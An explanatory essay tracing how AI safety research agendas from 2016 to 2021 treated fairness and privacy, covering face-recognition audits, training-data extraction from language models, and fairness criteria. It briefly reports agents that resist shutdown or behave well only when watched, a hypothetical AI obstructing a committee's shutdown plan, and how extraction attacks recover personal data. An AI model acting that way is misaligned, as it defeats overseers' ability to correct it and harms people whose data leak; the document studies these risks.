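The overall error rate depends heavily on who is in the photographs. In IJB-A, a benchmark published by the American government, 59.4 per cent of the people were lighter-skinned men and 4.4 per cent were darker-skinned women. If IBM's error rate for each group had stayed the same, its overall error on that mix of people would have been about 5 per cent instead of 12. This estimate is calculated from the published figures and ignores the greater variety of IJB-A's photographs. A company that tested its product on such a benchmark would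 have been misled about how well it worked.

Distributional shift is the obvious explanation for the errors, but the audit could not prove it because none of the three companies disclosed its training data. Buolamwini and Gebru suggested that darker skin might go together with facial shapes or styles of dress and grooming that were rare in that data. They ruled out the possibility that the African photographs were just of poorer quality. South Africa's photographs were consistent and high-resolution, and they showed people with a wide range of skin types, yet Microsoft's program mislabelled 23.8 per cent of the darker-skinned women in them and nobody else. LaCroix and Prince (2023), in the textbook chapter *Deep Learning and Ethics*, describe the audited programs as trained mainly on lighter-skinned faces, which is probably right, though the audit could not show it.

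The case meets the paper's definition of an accident whether or not the diagnosis is correct. A company that sells a program for labelling faces wants it to label them correctly, and this one failed badly for an identifiable group. If the companies didn't know, it was because they had not measured errors by group, and the definition explicitly includes carelessness about the learning process.

IBM's program also gave a confidence score with each label. For darker-skinned women the scores ranged from roughly 0.75 to 1, although only 65 per cent of the labels were correct. If users read the scores as probabilities, they overstate the program's accuracy for this group. Amodei and colleagues were especially worried about confident errors like these, because nothing alerts a human to check them.

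### Personal data in language models

A language model trained to predict the next word of a text can become able to repeat parts of its training data word for word. Nicholas Carlini, who later co-wrote *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, led two of the best-known studies of this. In *The Secret Sharer* (2019), he and his colleagues added invented secrets, such as a sentence containing a random number, to a model's training text. The trained model gave the planted number a higher probability than other numbers of the same form. This effect appeared early in training, so stopping sooner did not prevent it. They also recovered credit card and social security numbers from a model trained on a company's real emails.

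In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini and colleagues recovered training data from GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained on public web pages, without planting any text in that data. They had the model generate a large amount of text and picked out 1,800 passages that looked memorised, 604 of which they confirmed came from the training data. Some passages contained the names, phone numbers and addresses of private individuals, and the attack could recover text that appeared in only one training document.

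The training objective of a language model rewards a higher probability for every string of words in the data, including phone numbers, no matter whose they are. The model can therefore learn to recite a stranger's phone number even though nobody trained it for that purpose. This makes memorisation a side effect in the sense of the 2016 paper, and the subtitle of *The Secret Sharer* calls it "unintended memorization".

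An attacker who extracts training data is a malicious adversary, and Amodei and colleagues placed adversaries under security, which was also outside their agenda. But an attacker can only extract what the model has memorised, and an ordinary user may come across the same passage by chance. So it makes sense to treat the memorisation as an accident and the attack as a security problem. Carlini and colleagues argued that memorisation can breach privacy even when the training data are already public, as GPT-2's were, because privacy depends on context as well as secrecy. For example, a person who posts a phone number for one purpose has not agreed to have a chatbot hand it out.

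Engineers can use differential privacy to address this problem. In the 2019 experiments it stopped the extraction, even with privacy budgets too loose to give a strong theoretical guarantee. In 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter language model trained from the start with a privacy budget (ε) of at most 2. When its developers gave it the first 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) of training passages, they detected no tendency to reproduce the next 50 exactly. The guarantee applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens, so the model can still learn information that many documents repeat. Google's researchers described its abilities as comparable to those of models trained without differential privacy about five years earlier, which is a large sacrifice for most developers.

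### Average error and the worst-off group

Standard training minimises average error, and this creates the same blind spot for fairness as for robustness. Suppose that a system makes errors on 5 per cent of cases for 90 per cent of its users, and on 35 per cent of cases for the other 10 per cent. Its average error is

0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 35% = 8%.

An engineer who sees only the average cannot distinguish this system from one that errs 8 per cent of the time for everyone.

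Let L_g(θ) be the expected loss in group g of a model with parameters θ, and let π_g be that group's share of the data. Standard training looks for the θ that minimises the weighted sum

Σ_g π_g L_g(θ).

A method called group distributionally robust optimisation looks for the θ that minimises

max_g L_g(θ),

which is the loss of whichever group does worst. Suppose that the engineer could also build a system with an error of 10 per cent in both groups. Standard training prefers the first system, because 8 is less than 10. The robust method prefers the second, because 10 is less than 35. Most users then get twice as many errors as before, which some of them may consider unfair.

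An average over groups can never exceed the highest value among them, so the worst group's loss is also the highest average loss that any change in the mix of groups could produce. Minimising that loss therefore both helps the worst-off group and protects the system against one kind of distributional shift, in which the groups stay the same but their proportions change.

Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, tested the method on both kinds of problem. In one, a network had to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds in pictures where the background usually matched the bird. In another, it had to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, few of whom were blond men. Networks trained in the standard way used the background or the person's sex as a shortcut and did badly on the rare combinations.

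Changing the objective alone was not enough, because a large network can fit its training examples almost perfectly. Every group's training loss is then close to zero, and the maximum is uninformative. Sagawa and colleagues also had to keep the network from fitting the examples so closely. With that change, accuracy on the worst group rose by 10 to 40 percentage points across the two image tasks and a language task. The algorithm treated a waterbird on land and a man with blond hair the same way. But it needs to know which group each training example belongs to, and somebody has to choose the groups.

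### One constraint for grades and insulin

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, went further and handled discrimination and physical harm with the same constraint. A later version of the work appeared in *Science* in 2019 as *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*. They wanted a learning algorithm whose user could define unacceptable behaviour without knowing what causes it. Their constraint is

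P(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

Here D is the training data, a is the learning algorithm, and a(D) is the model it returns. The user chooses a function g, which is positive when the model's behaviour is unacceptable, and δ, the highest acceptable probability of getting such a model. With δ = 0.05, the algorithm must return an acceptable model with a probability of at least 95 per cent. The result is uncertain because the training data are a random sample and may be unrepresentative.

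The algorithm cannot measure g directly, because g describes how the model will behave on people who are not in the data. Instead, it uses a standard statistical test, such as Student's t-test, to compute a bound on g from the data. If it cannot find a model that passes, it returns "No Solution Found".

Their fairness experiment used the records of 43,303 students. The task was to predict a student's average grade over the first three semesters at university from nine entrance exams. Three standard methods predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women. The two errors differed by about 0.3 points on a four-point scale, according to UMass' *AI Safety*, the research group's website. Thomas and colleagues defined unacceptable behaviour as a difference of more than 0.05 points, so that

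g = |mean error for men − mean error for women| − 0.05.

With δ at about 0.05, both versions of their algorithm kept the difference within the limit. This is a modest form of fairness because it concerns only averages. A model could satisfy it and still be very wrong about individual women, as long as its overestimates and underestimates cancelled out.

The safety experiment was about insulin dosing for people with type 1 diabetes. Before a meal, a patient has to decide how much insulin to inject, and too large a dose causes hypoglycaemia, or dangerously low blood sugar. The algorithm's task was to improve the rule for choosing a dose. g was the expected amount of hypoglycaemia under the new rule minus the expected amount under the old one, so it was positive whenever the new rule increased expected hypoglycaemia.

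In 200 trials on a detailed simulator of human metabolism, a standard algorithm often proposed rules that increased hypoglycaemia, even though its objective penalised it. Thomas and colleagues' algorithm never did, and could find improvements with three to six months of data. No patients took part, so the result depends on how realistic the simulator is.

In both experiments, the algorithm must keep a user's measure of harm, g, below zero with high probability. The mathematics is the same whether g measures low blood sugar or low predictions for women. UMass presents both experiments under the heading "AI Safety", which suggests that it considers fairness part of safety research.

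Thomas and colleagues distinguished their work from the 2016 agenda. They cited Amodei and colleagues for the problem of behaviour "that the user never considered", which their own method does not address because somebody has to think of a harm before defining it mathematically. This separates harms people have thought of from harms they haven't, but fairness and safety both include harms of each kind. The health algorithm's makers had apparently not considered that sick patients might have low medical costs, while a designer can easily foresee a robot breaking a vase.

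### Harm that the operator wants or accepts

The definition does not cover harm that a system's operator intends. LaCroix and Prince discuss intentional misuse separately from misaligned objectives, and their examples include authoritarian states that use face recognition to identify and silence protesters. The software works correctly here, and reducing its errors would help the police find more protesters.

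The same technology can therefore cause both kinds of harm. Buolamwini and Gebru cited an investigation which found that police face recognition networks covered at least 117 million Americans, and that African Americans were more likely than others to be subject to searches. Equal error rates would reduce wrongful matches but would not change how often the police search for black people, or whether any of those 117 million agreed to be in the network. Much of the public concern about privacy is similar, since companies and governments usually collect personal data on purpose. Amodei and colleagues listed this kind of problem separately, under abuse and policy.

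Some harm falls between intended harm and accidents because the operator does not seek it but knowingly tolerates it. In Varshney and Alemzadeh's example, a lender can make slightly better predictions by using surnames that reveal caste. The lender does not aim to discriminate, but knows that using the surnames has this effect and keeps them anyway. Whether this is an accident depends on which wording of the 2016 definition is used. It would fit the abstract's "unintended and harmful behavior", since the lender foresees the discrimination without intending it. But the fuller version in the paper's second section refers to "harmful and unexpected results", which would exclude this case because the lender expected the result.

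The lender's system probably doesn't count as an accident, because the definition requires poor design. The lender made a trade-off and got the expected result, so there is no mistake for an engineer to correct. The lender's priorities or the law have to change instead. If decent treatment of applicants counted as a common-sense constraint that a good designer would have respected whatever the lender wanted, then "poor design" would mean any design that wrongs somebody, and the difference between accidents and abuse would disappear.

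### When fairness criteria conflict

Some disputes remain even when everyone means well and nobody has made a mistake. Alexandra Chouldechova, a statistician, showed why in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017), using an identity that holds for any system which sorts people into higher and lower risk. It involves four quantities:

- p, the base rate, is the share of a group who go on to reoffend.
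- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of those labelled higher risk who go on to reoffend.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the system labelled low risk.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders whom it labelled higher risk.

In a group of N people, pN reoffend, and the system correctly labels pN(1 − FNR) of them higher risk. For each correct label there are (1 − PPV)/PPV incorrect ones, by the definition of PPV. Multiplying these gives the number of people wrongly labelled higher risk. There are (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend, and dividing by that number gives

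FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

Now take two groups of 1,000 people, with a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2 in both.

| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffend and have a higher-risk label | 400 | 160 |
| Do not reoffend but have a higher-risk label | 100 | 40 |
| Do not reoffend, in total | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 0.20 | 0.05 |

Higher-risk labels are correct 80 per cent of the time in both groups, and the system misses the same share of reoffenders in each. Even so, a person who will not reoffend is four times as likely to be labelled higher risk in the group with the higher base rate. An engineer could equalise the false positive rates at 0.20 by labelling 160 of the other group's non-reoffenders higher risk instead of 40, but then only half of that group's higher-risk labels would be correct. Unless the base rates are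 equal or every higher-risk label is correct, the groups must differ in the reliability of the label, the share of reoffenders missed or the false positive rate.

ProPublica's figures for COMPAS follow this pattern. The midpoints between the values it found for black and white defendants are a PPV of 0.61 and an FNR of 0.38. If the score had had these values for both groups, base rates of 51 and 39 per cent would still have produced false positive rates of about 41 per cent for black defendants and 25 per cent for white ones. The actual rates were 45 and 23 per cent, so most of the gap would have remained.

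But those base rates measure arrests, which are only a proxy for crimes. Part of the conflict between criteria may therefore come from the proxy, as in the health algorithm, and better data would reduce that part. Any real difference in base rates would still leave a conflict.

The definition of an accident assumes that the designer already has an objective, so it cannot settle the remaining dispute over which objective to have. Andrus, Dean and colleagues (2021), in *AI Development for the Public Interest*, describe the choice among fairness criteria as a set of normative judgements about which biases must be mitigated. Thomas and colleagues' method does not make this choice either. It can enforce any of five common definitions of fairness, but it returns "No Solution Found" if the user asks for incompatible ones.

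### Are accidents failures that everyone recognises?

A defender of the 2016 paper could argue that this is why fairness belongs elsewhere. Everyone agrees that a robot should not put a wet mop in an electrical outlet, so engineers can start work at once. Fairness first requires a political or moral decision, which machine learning researchers have no special authority to make. LaCroix and Prince similarly divide the problem of aligning AI with human values into technical and normative parts. They mention reward hacking and safe exploration, two of the 2016 paper's five problems, as examples that may have purely technical solutions.

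The argument is sound for the choice between equal predictive value and equal error rates. It is a much weaker reason to leave out the whole subject, because many failures of fairness are not controversial, and people who disagree about the best criterion can still agree that a system is bad by all of them. Nobody defended giving extra care to healthier patients ahead of sicker ones, and the manufacturer helped correct the problem. No respectable theory of fairness would justify a commercial product that mislabels a third of darker-skinned women and almost no lighter-skinned men.

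People also agree less about accidents than the robot examples suggest. Amodei and colleagues wrote, "If everyone likes a side effect, there's no need to avoid it", but they did not discuss what to do when some people like it and others don't. The insulin experiment also relied on a judgement about which harm matters more, though one most people would accept. A smaller dose lowers the risk of hypoglycaemia but can leave blood sugar too high, and Thomas and colleagues constrained only the risk of hypoglycaemia because doctors generally consider it worse.

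Amodei and colleagues counted more than physical damage as accidents, and their examples include offensive text and a misjudged medical diagnosis. A narrower definition has some support in ordinary usage. Andrus and colleagues, who compared three fields of AI research, used "accident" for physical mishaps and associated the word with robotics. In their scheme, fairness research was about inequity and AI safety was about extinction. If Amodei and colleagues had limited accidents to physical damage, the health algorithm and the face programs would clearly have been outside their subject.

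The paper's definition covers discrimination and leaks of personal data that result from a bad proxy, unrepresentative data or careless training, provided the designer did not foresee them. It excludes surveillance and discrimination that an operator wants, and it doesn't determine which fairness criterion to adopt. The fuller version of the definition also excludes harm that the designer knew about and tolerated, so what counts as an accident can change as people learn more. The maker of the health algorithm could credibly say in 2019 that it had not known of the harm, but a company that made the same choice for the same purpose today would struggle to call the result unexpected.

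## Where did the agendas of 2017 to 2020 place fairness and privacy?

The 2016 paper defined accidents broadly enough to include many cases of discrimination and leaked personal data, so researchers who built on it could have studied fairness and privacy without changing its terms, but they mostly did not. DeepMind, the London company owned by Google's parent, left both subjects off its published list of safety problems and assigned them to a separate ethics unit. The agenda that discussed fairness in the most depth classed it as a "non-safety issue" but used mathematics from fairness research.

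### DeepMind's gridworlds

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) turned safety problems into small computer games. An agent moves one cell at a time on a grid of at most 10 by 10 cells, and typically earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 for every step. A second score, which the agent never sees, reflects what its designers really want. In one game, a box stands in the way. If the agent takes the short route, it pushes the box into a spot from which the box can't be moved back, and loses 5 or 10 points on the hidden score. The longer route keeps the box movable but takes more steps, which lowers the visible score. The two standard learning algorithms the team tried became good at collecting visible points but did badly on the hidden score in games of this kind.

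The games cover eight problems, including all but scalable oversight from the 2016 paper's five. The new ones include agents that resist being switched off and agents that behave well only while a supervisor is watching. Leike and colleagues also listed subjects they had omitted, such as interpretability and problems with several agents, and explained that they left these out because they were hard to express as grids, not because they were unimportant. Fairness and privacy are not among the eight problems or the listed omissions.

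The paper probably left out fairness and privacy because of how it selected its problems. It chose them with very powerful future agents in mind and called them complementary to the short-term challenges of deploying existing systems. Most people in 2017 would have counted discrimination and data leaks among those short-term challenges. The format was also an obstacle, since unequal treatment is hard to study on a board with no people. In the game about switching the agent off, for example, the reason for interrupting it is that it might collide with warehouse workers, whom the paper describes as "not shown".

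The idea of two scores suits fairness rather well, though. Leike and colleagues call any problem where the two scores differ a specification problem. By that definition, the health algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues audited had a specification problem, and it was already in use for choosing patients when the gridworlds paper appeared.

### DeepMind's safety researchers and its ethics unit

In September 2018 DeepMind's safety researchers started a blog. In its first post, Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini proposed a broader scheme that divided technical safety into specification, robustness and assurance (Vika, 2018, *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog*). Roughly, these mean defining what a system is for, making it withstand surprises, and monitoring and controlling it once it is running. Ortega and Maini thought the three areas covered "a sufficiently wide spectrum" to organise current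 and future research.

None of the three headings mentions fairness or privacy, but each could cover them. A biased proxy is a fault of specification, a program that fails on unfamiliar faces lacks robustness, and measuring errors for each group is a form of assurance. Analytics India Magazine described the team as looking for both near-term and long-term risks, so the scheme did not have to exclude present-day harms. It is unclear from the headings alone whether discrimination counted as a safety problem.

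A year earlier, in October 2017, DeepMind had launched a separate unit, Ethics & Society. According to AI Business' *Google's DeepMind Forms New AI Ethics Group*, the unit's key challenges included privacy, transparency, fairness, economic impacts, governance and accountability. DeepMind (2017) said the unit would draw on experts from the humanities and social sciences, people from civil society, and technical insights from its own staff. SiliconANGLE's *Following health data controversy, Google’s DeepMind forms AI ethics unit* (2017) reported that the unit had eight people and that DeepMind hoped to triple its size within a year.

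DeepMind had a recent reason to care about privacy, because Britain's information commissioner had ruled against a trial in which the company used National Health Service data. TechCentral.ie's *Google's DeepMind launches ethics unit* predicted that DeepMind's new ethics unit would repair some of the damage to the company's image. In a December post, DeepMind (2017) said it looked forward to examining "bias and discrimination in algorithms" with the Partnership on AI, a group of companies, academics and non-profits that it had co-chaired that year.

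Under this arrangement, DeepMind hired people to work on fairness and privacy, whereas the 2016 paper only expressed support for such work. The division wasn't strict, since the unit's questions also included AI risks and their management, according to IBTimes UK. It was also sensible in one way, because sociologists are more likely than engineers to ask how a dataset came to be skewed. But several of the remedies that researchers had found by 2020 are changes to training, such as predicting illness instead of cost or minimising the worst group's error. A separate ethics unit can only recommend those changes to the people who train the models.

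### Privacy in security research and in verification

Privacy had a firmer place in research that began by considering attackers. Protecting confidential information is one of the oldest goals of computer security, and it is central to *SoK: Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2018), a survey of the field by Nicolas Papernot and colleagues. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), by Miles Brundage and dozens of co-authors, is about how outsiders can check developers' claims about their systems, and it includes privacy-preserving machine learning among the tools for supporting those claims. Both works treat privacy as a technical subject, as the 2016 paper's reading list had, but neither work's argument depended on whether privacy was part of AI safety.

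### Fairness as a "non-safety issue"

In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), Andrew Critch and David Krueger examined 29 research directions for their potential to help prevent human extinction. They considered existing AI systems too limited to threaten humanity's survival. They classed some problems with these systems, such as self-driving car crashes, as safety problems whose solutions might carry over to more powerful systems, but they called fairness, accountability and transparency "non-safety issues which could later become relevant to existential safety".

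They justified the label by saying that many such problems pose no "immediate and direct" risk to people's bodies or property, and so are not often considered safety problems. This partly describes how people used the word "safety". The criterion is narrower than the 2016 definition of an accident, which covered offensive text, and it depends heavily on the words "immediate and direct". A patient who misses out on extra nursing because software underrated her illness may well be physically harmed, though less directly than a pedestrian hit by a car.

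Critch and Krueger saw government as the link between fairness and human survival. Human institutions can endanger the public if nobody runs them ethically, and the same will be true of institutions that control very powerful AI. On this account, a biased lending model does not itself make extinction more likely, but the risk depends on whether people know how to hold powerful systems to ethical standards by the time those systems could do irreversible damage.

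Like Amodei and colleagues, they added a disclaimer, which said that their neglect of many social issues was "in no way intended as an appraisal of their importance" and came from a wish to keep the document focused. They also hoped for "fruitful collaborations" between work on existential safety and work on present-day ethics, and they worked out an example. The 2016 paper had expressed a similar hope without working out an example.

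### Keeping secrets from an AI system

A member of a committee that oversees a powerful AI system might suspect that the system is pursuing the wrong goals and want to propose shutting it down. If the system might learn of the proposal and make a shutdown harder, she may prefer to keep quiet, especially if she expects to lose the vote. Critch and Krueger compared this to an employee's performance review, which works better when the reviewers can talk in private.

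Locked rooms and encryption can fail to keep the committee's private discussions from the system it oversees, so the designers could also build the system to ignore those discussions if it came across them. Critch and Krueger noticed that this is mathematically very similar to preventing discrimination. The system must not let the discussions affect its behaviour, just as a fair lender must not let race affect its decisions. They suggested building on existing fairness methods, including those in the paper by Hardt and colleagues that introduced equalised odds.

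Carrying equalised odds over to the committee would give a condition like

Pr{action | shutdown discussed, message m} = Pr{action | shutdown not discussed, message m}

for every action the system might take and every official message m that the committee might send it. The system may respond to what the committee formally tells it, but for any given message, what the members said beforehand must make no difference. Probabilities like these describe many occasions, and a committee may discuss a shutdown only once. Methods based on causal models, which Critch and Krueger also cited, probably fit better, because they try to remove the paths by which a piece of information influences a decision.

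Critch and Krueger tentatively suggested that differential privacy might let new members join the committee without revealing too much about their influence on its decisions. Taken literally, this would limit members' influence as well as hide it, because under a strict privacy budget a member's participation could barely change the probability of any decision. That would be a problem if only one member had spotted a dangerous fault. Critch and Krueger wrote only that the principles could "perhaps" be generalised, and they would have to be generalised to avoid this problem.

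The paper itself raises two difficulties. If the system never reacts to leaked secrets, the committee may not notice the leaks, and the accumulated secrets would be available to anyone who later disables the safeguard. The next item on its list also conflicts with this approach, because it proposes that AI systems model how a committee deliberates in order to serve it better.

Here fairness and privacy form part of a safety mechanism, a larger role than the 2016 paper gave them. But the mechanism protects the people who control the system. Other people's privacy comes up mainly as background, for example in a remark that institutions collaborating on global health research may struggle to negotiate privacy policies for patients.

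### Critch's ratings of research areas

Five months later, Critch (2020) scored ten existing fields on helpfulness, educational value and neglect in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, a post on an online forum for alignment researchers. He called the scores "entirely subjective". Helpfulness measures how much contributions to a field are likely to help existential safety, taking possible misuse into account. Educational value measures how much someone already worried about extinction would gain by learning about the field or contributing to it. Neglect measures how far technical progress falls short of what he thought necessary.

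| Research area | Helpfulness | Educational value | Neglect in 2015 | Neglect in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 8 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| Accountability | 8 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| Computational social choice | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| Human-robot interaction | 6 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Fairness | 6 | 5 | 7 | 3 |
| Minimising side effects | 4 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Agent foundations | 3 | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | 2 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
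| Robustness to distributional shift | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Preference learning | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

(All scores are out of 10. Computational social choice studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, agent foundations is the theory of decision-making agents, and preference learning means inferring what people want.)

The table nearly reverses the priorities of the 2016 agenda. Side effects and distributional shift, two of that paper's five problems, score 4 and 1, while fairness, which its authors set aside, scores 6. Critch also wrote, on a forum devoted to alignment, that he thought progress in AI alignment was "generally unhelpful" to existential safety, and he apologised for any offence.

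He reasoned that robustness, preference learning and alignment all make AI products more usable, so companies would release powerful systems sooner and governments would have less time to agree on treaties. He also expected most of the danger to come from many people and many AI systems interacting, whereas alignment research usually considers one person and one system. Fairness research at least considers many people affected by one system. The 2020 report had made the related complaint that the 2016 paper's research directions did not directly address systems serving several stakeholders, since the question of whose interests count hardly arises when the standard is a single designer's intention.

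Privacy has no row in the table. The closest match is a passage under accountability that praises the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's privacy law. Critch valued the law because lawmakers had decided to regulate what technology companies do with data, and could now improve the rules without debating again whether to regulate. He did not discuss whether it had protected anybody's data. He wanted similar accountability for private uses of computing power, since a company can build a dangerous system with very little data.

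### Fairness research as preparation for governing AI

Critch listed four hopes for fairness research. First, fairness researchers practise writing down values that serve a whole society and that most people could accept. Second, they "take off their blinders" and notice the society around their inventions. Third, they are sensitive to unfair uses of power, and it is unfair, among other things, to expose all of humanity to a risk without asking. Fourth, their work helps to satisfy and legitimise what he called governance demands, meaning social and political pressure on AI developers to produce or avoid certain effects on society.

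The most developed argument in Critch's post is that computer scientists can make a future law more likely by solving the technical problem of complying with it in advance, as long as they don't exaggerate how complete the solution is. Legislators rarely require something that looks technically impossible. A company can truthfully say that nobody could comply if the necessary methods are ten years away, but that excuse is much weaker if researchers have already published them. Critch considered solving such problems early the most important work a computer scientist could do for existential safety. His examples of governance demands include both "AI technology should be fair" and "AI technology should not lead to human extinction", and he thought that meeting the first would help establish that society can make demands of AI at all.

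This is plausible, since researchers had given regulators practical methods by 2020. Auditors could measure a model's error rates by group, and engineers could train a model to equalise them. It is less clear that success in regulating fairness would help regulators prevent human extinction. They can test a lending model on past applicants and order a correction, but they have no past cases of human extinction to learn from. Auditors, reporting duties and officials who understand the technology might still be useful for both.

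The scoring system counts only effects on existential safety, so none of the four hopes is that fewer people will suffer unfair decisions. Research that saved thousands of people from being wrongly rejected by a lender would earn no points for that. The 6 is therefore not a judgement of how much fairness matters. The same rule applies to every other field in the table.

It is harder to tell whether Critch valued fairness research for what it teaches. He scored it lower for education than for helpfulness, which suggests he did not. But two of the four hopes he listed under helpfulness concern how researchers learn to think, and his explanation of the educational score mostly refers back to those four hopes. His choice of exemplary papers also suggests that he valued what the research teaches. One of them, by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, is another proof that fairness criteria conflict. A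 company could use that result to argue that a demand is infeasible, but Critch included the paper among those he considered valuable mostly for their attention to values that are difficult to codify.

In the discussion under the post, Critch gave a reason that concerns the systems themselves rather than the researchers' education. He wrote that AI systems need to fit into society, which involves being "transparent, legibly beneficial, and legibly fair". Otherwise, he argued, people will fight over what the systems are doing and whom they favour, and the instability will raise the risk of catastrophe. Fairness is still a means to survival in this argument. It must also be legible, because a fair system would cause the same fights if no one could show that it was fair, though a system that only looked fair might avoid them for years.

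Unfair models may also create long-term risk directly. According to *Fairness in AI and Its Long-Term Implications on Society*, biased models can worsen the circumstances of some groups, developers then train new models on data that reflect those worse circumstances, and the growing disadvantage puts society under stress. If so, correcting an unfair lending model reduces a long-term risk even if its designers learn nothing from the exercise.

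### Objections from other alignment researchers

Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the 2016 paper, disputed the low scores for robustness and alignment. Critch assumed that companies release a system once it is reliable enough, so better methods bring the release forward without making the released system safer. Christiano thought it more plausible that companies weigh several qualities together. For example, if a company releases a product once the sum of its reliability and speed passes some level, better methods for reliability would lead to more reliable, though slower, products. Critch answered that reliability dominates such decisions so strongly that he could treat it as the only factor.

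Critch did not apply this worry to fairness in his post, though it seems to fit. The companies whose face programs Buolamwini and Gebru tested had a commercial reason to reduce errors on darker-skinned women, because a program with fewer of these errors is easier to sell to the police. If robustness research scores a 1 because it speeds up deployment, fairness research should lose some points for the same reason. Critch could reply that fairness research also strengthens the public's position against companies, which robustness research does not. That may justify some gap between the two scores, but it's hard to see how it justifies one as wide as 6 against 1.

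Daniel Filan, another commenter, questioned whether governance demands deserve this much help, because established companies sometimes capture their regulators and use the rules to keep out competitors, and legislators sometimes regulate activities they don't understand. He also objected to treating the European Union's data law as a decision by European humanity. He wanted researchers to support legitimate demands without presuming that most demands are legitimate. This is a practical difficulty for fairness because its criteria conflict, and the law may come to require whichever one researchers make easiest to satisfy. Critch replied that he admired the data law because governments had begun to weigh in on how far companies may design systems that reason about people, not because he saw it as a typical example of regulation.

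Another comment under Critch's post traced the disagreement to a belief about institutions. Critch emphasised fields like fairness because he thought that humanity could learn to govern itself in the face of powerful AI. Some others who worried about extinction thought that existing power structures were stuck in bad patterns and that trying to improve them was largely a waste of time. Critch's case for fairness research would do little to persuade them, however good the research was.

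## What changed in the 2021 agenda, "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety"?

Less than a year after Critch rated fairness above side effects and distributional shift, four researchers published "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety", a successor to the 2016 paper. John Schulman of OpenAI and Jacob Steinhardt, by then at Berkeley, had co-written the original. They were joined by Dan Hendrycks, also at Berkeley, and Nicholas Carlini of Google, who had led the experiments that extracted personal data from language models. Although Carlini was well known for privacy research, the new paper again left out privacy, along with fairness.

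### Long-term and long-tail risks

The new agenda, by Hendrycks and colleagues, defines ML safety research as work that aims to make the adoption of machine learning "more beneficial, with emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks", rather than in terms of accidents. Long-term risks come from later, more capable systems, and long-tail risks come from rare but very damaging events. Their example of a long-tail event is the Flash Crash of 2010, when automated trading systems overreacted to odd market conditions, set off a feedback loop and wiped out a trillion dollars of share value within minutes.

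This definition does not depend on the designer's intention, so it covers deliberate harm, such as a cyberattack. Its first half also covers fairness and privacy, since a lending model is surely more beneficial if it treats applicants fairly and keeps their records private. The second half narrows the subject, because discrimination by software is usually neither distant nor rare. The health algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues audited, for example, routinely passed over sicker black patients.

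Hendrycks and colleagues also say they focus on problems where greater capabilities can be expected to reduce safety, or that will otherwise get harder within the decade. It is unclear whether fairness qualifies. A more capable face-analysis program would probably make fewer errors on everyone, while a more accurate predictor of medical costs would have been just as biased when used to predict illness. The case for privacy is stronger, because Carlini's study of GPT-2 found that larger versions memorised more of their training data than smaller ones.

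An appendix scores each problem from one to three for importance, neglectedness and tractability. A problem gets the lowest importance score if progress on it would reduce the risk of catastrophes, and the highest if progress would directly reduce the risk of "more plausible permanent catastrophes". Fixing a biased lending model would therefore not earn even the lowest importance score, although the paper's definition of ML safety covers benefit in general.

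### The four areas

Hendrycks and colleagues use the example of a wet floor to explain their four areas. The wet floor is a hazard, but the risk also depends on how many people walk on it and how badly a fall would hurt them. Drying the floor with a fan reduces the hazard, a warning sign reduces exposure, and young adults are less vulnerable than the elderly.

Robustness research makes systems less vulnerable to unusual events and to attackers. A self-driving car, for example, has to obey a partly covered stop sign and ignore one on a shirt. Monitoring research helps human operators notice hazards, for instance by detecting unfamiliar inputs or making a model's stated confidence match its accuracy. Alignment research tries to give systems objectives that reflect human values, and it includes several of the 2016 paper's problems under other names, such as "proxy gaming" for reward hacking.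 Systemic safety research uses machine learning to make the surroundings of AI systems safer, for example by detecting intruders on computer networks or giving political leaders better forecasts during a crisis.

The comparison of young and elderly people shows that one hazard can put some people at more risk than others, which could have led to a discussion of fairness. But in the agenda, robustness research makes machine learning systems less vulnerable, rather than people, and none of the twelve problems under the four headings is about how risk is divided among people.

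The agenda's category of "institutional and societal risks" doesn't fill this gap. The category, which Hendrycks and colleagues adapted from a US Department of Defense risk framework, covers threats to institutions' ability to operate in an "efficient, informed, and prudent way". A court could meet that standard and still make more mistakes about black defendants than about white ones.

### The six related problems, five years later

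In the agenda's sixth section, Hendrycks and colleagues mention a large body of work on the societal consequences of machine learning, and name AI policy, privacy, fairness and ethics. They then write, "We strongly support research on these related areas." Their list adds ethics to the one in the matching sentence by Amodei and colleagues, and omits security and economics.

The agenda's next sentence mentions scope only to explain which papers the section will review. It gives no reason for treating fairness and privacy as separate subjects from safety.

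There are also fewer references on these topics than in 2016. Fairness has one, the paper by Hardt and colleagues on equalised odds, down from six. Privacy has two, the paper by Abadi and colleagues and one on membership inference, working out from a model's behaviour whether somebody's record was in its training data. The reference for ethics is Iason Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*. Alignment is one of the agenda's own four areas, so the line between safety and its related areas can't have been very strict.

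Hendrycks and colleagues call their agenda a "revised and expanded collection of concrete problems", but they do not say what they did with the related problems from 2016. A comparison of the two texts suggests that the new agenda adds three of those six problems and part of a fourth, but still leaves out fairness and privacy.

| Related problem in 2016 | Place in the 2021 agenda | Passage |
|---|---|---|
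| Security | Robustness, as adversarial robustness | Adversaries "can easily manipulate vulnerabilities in ML systems" |
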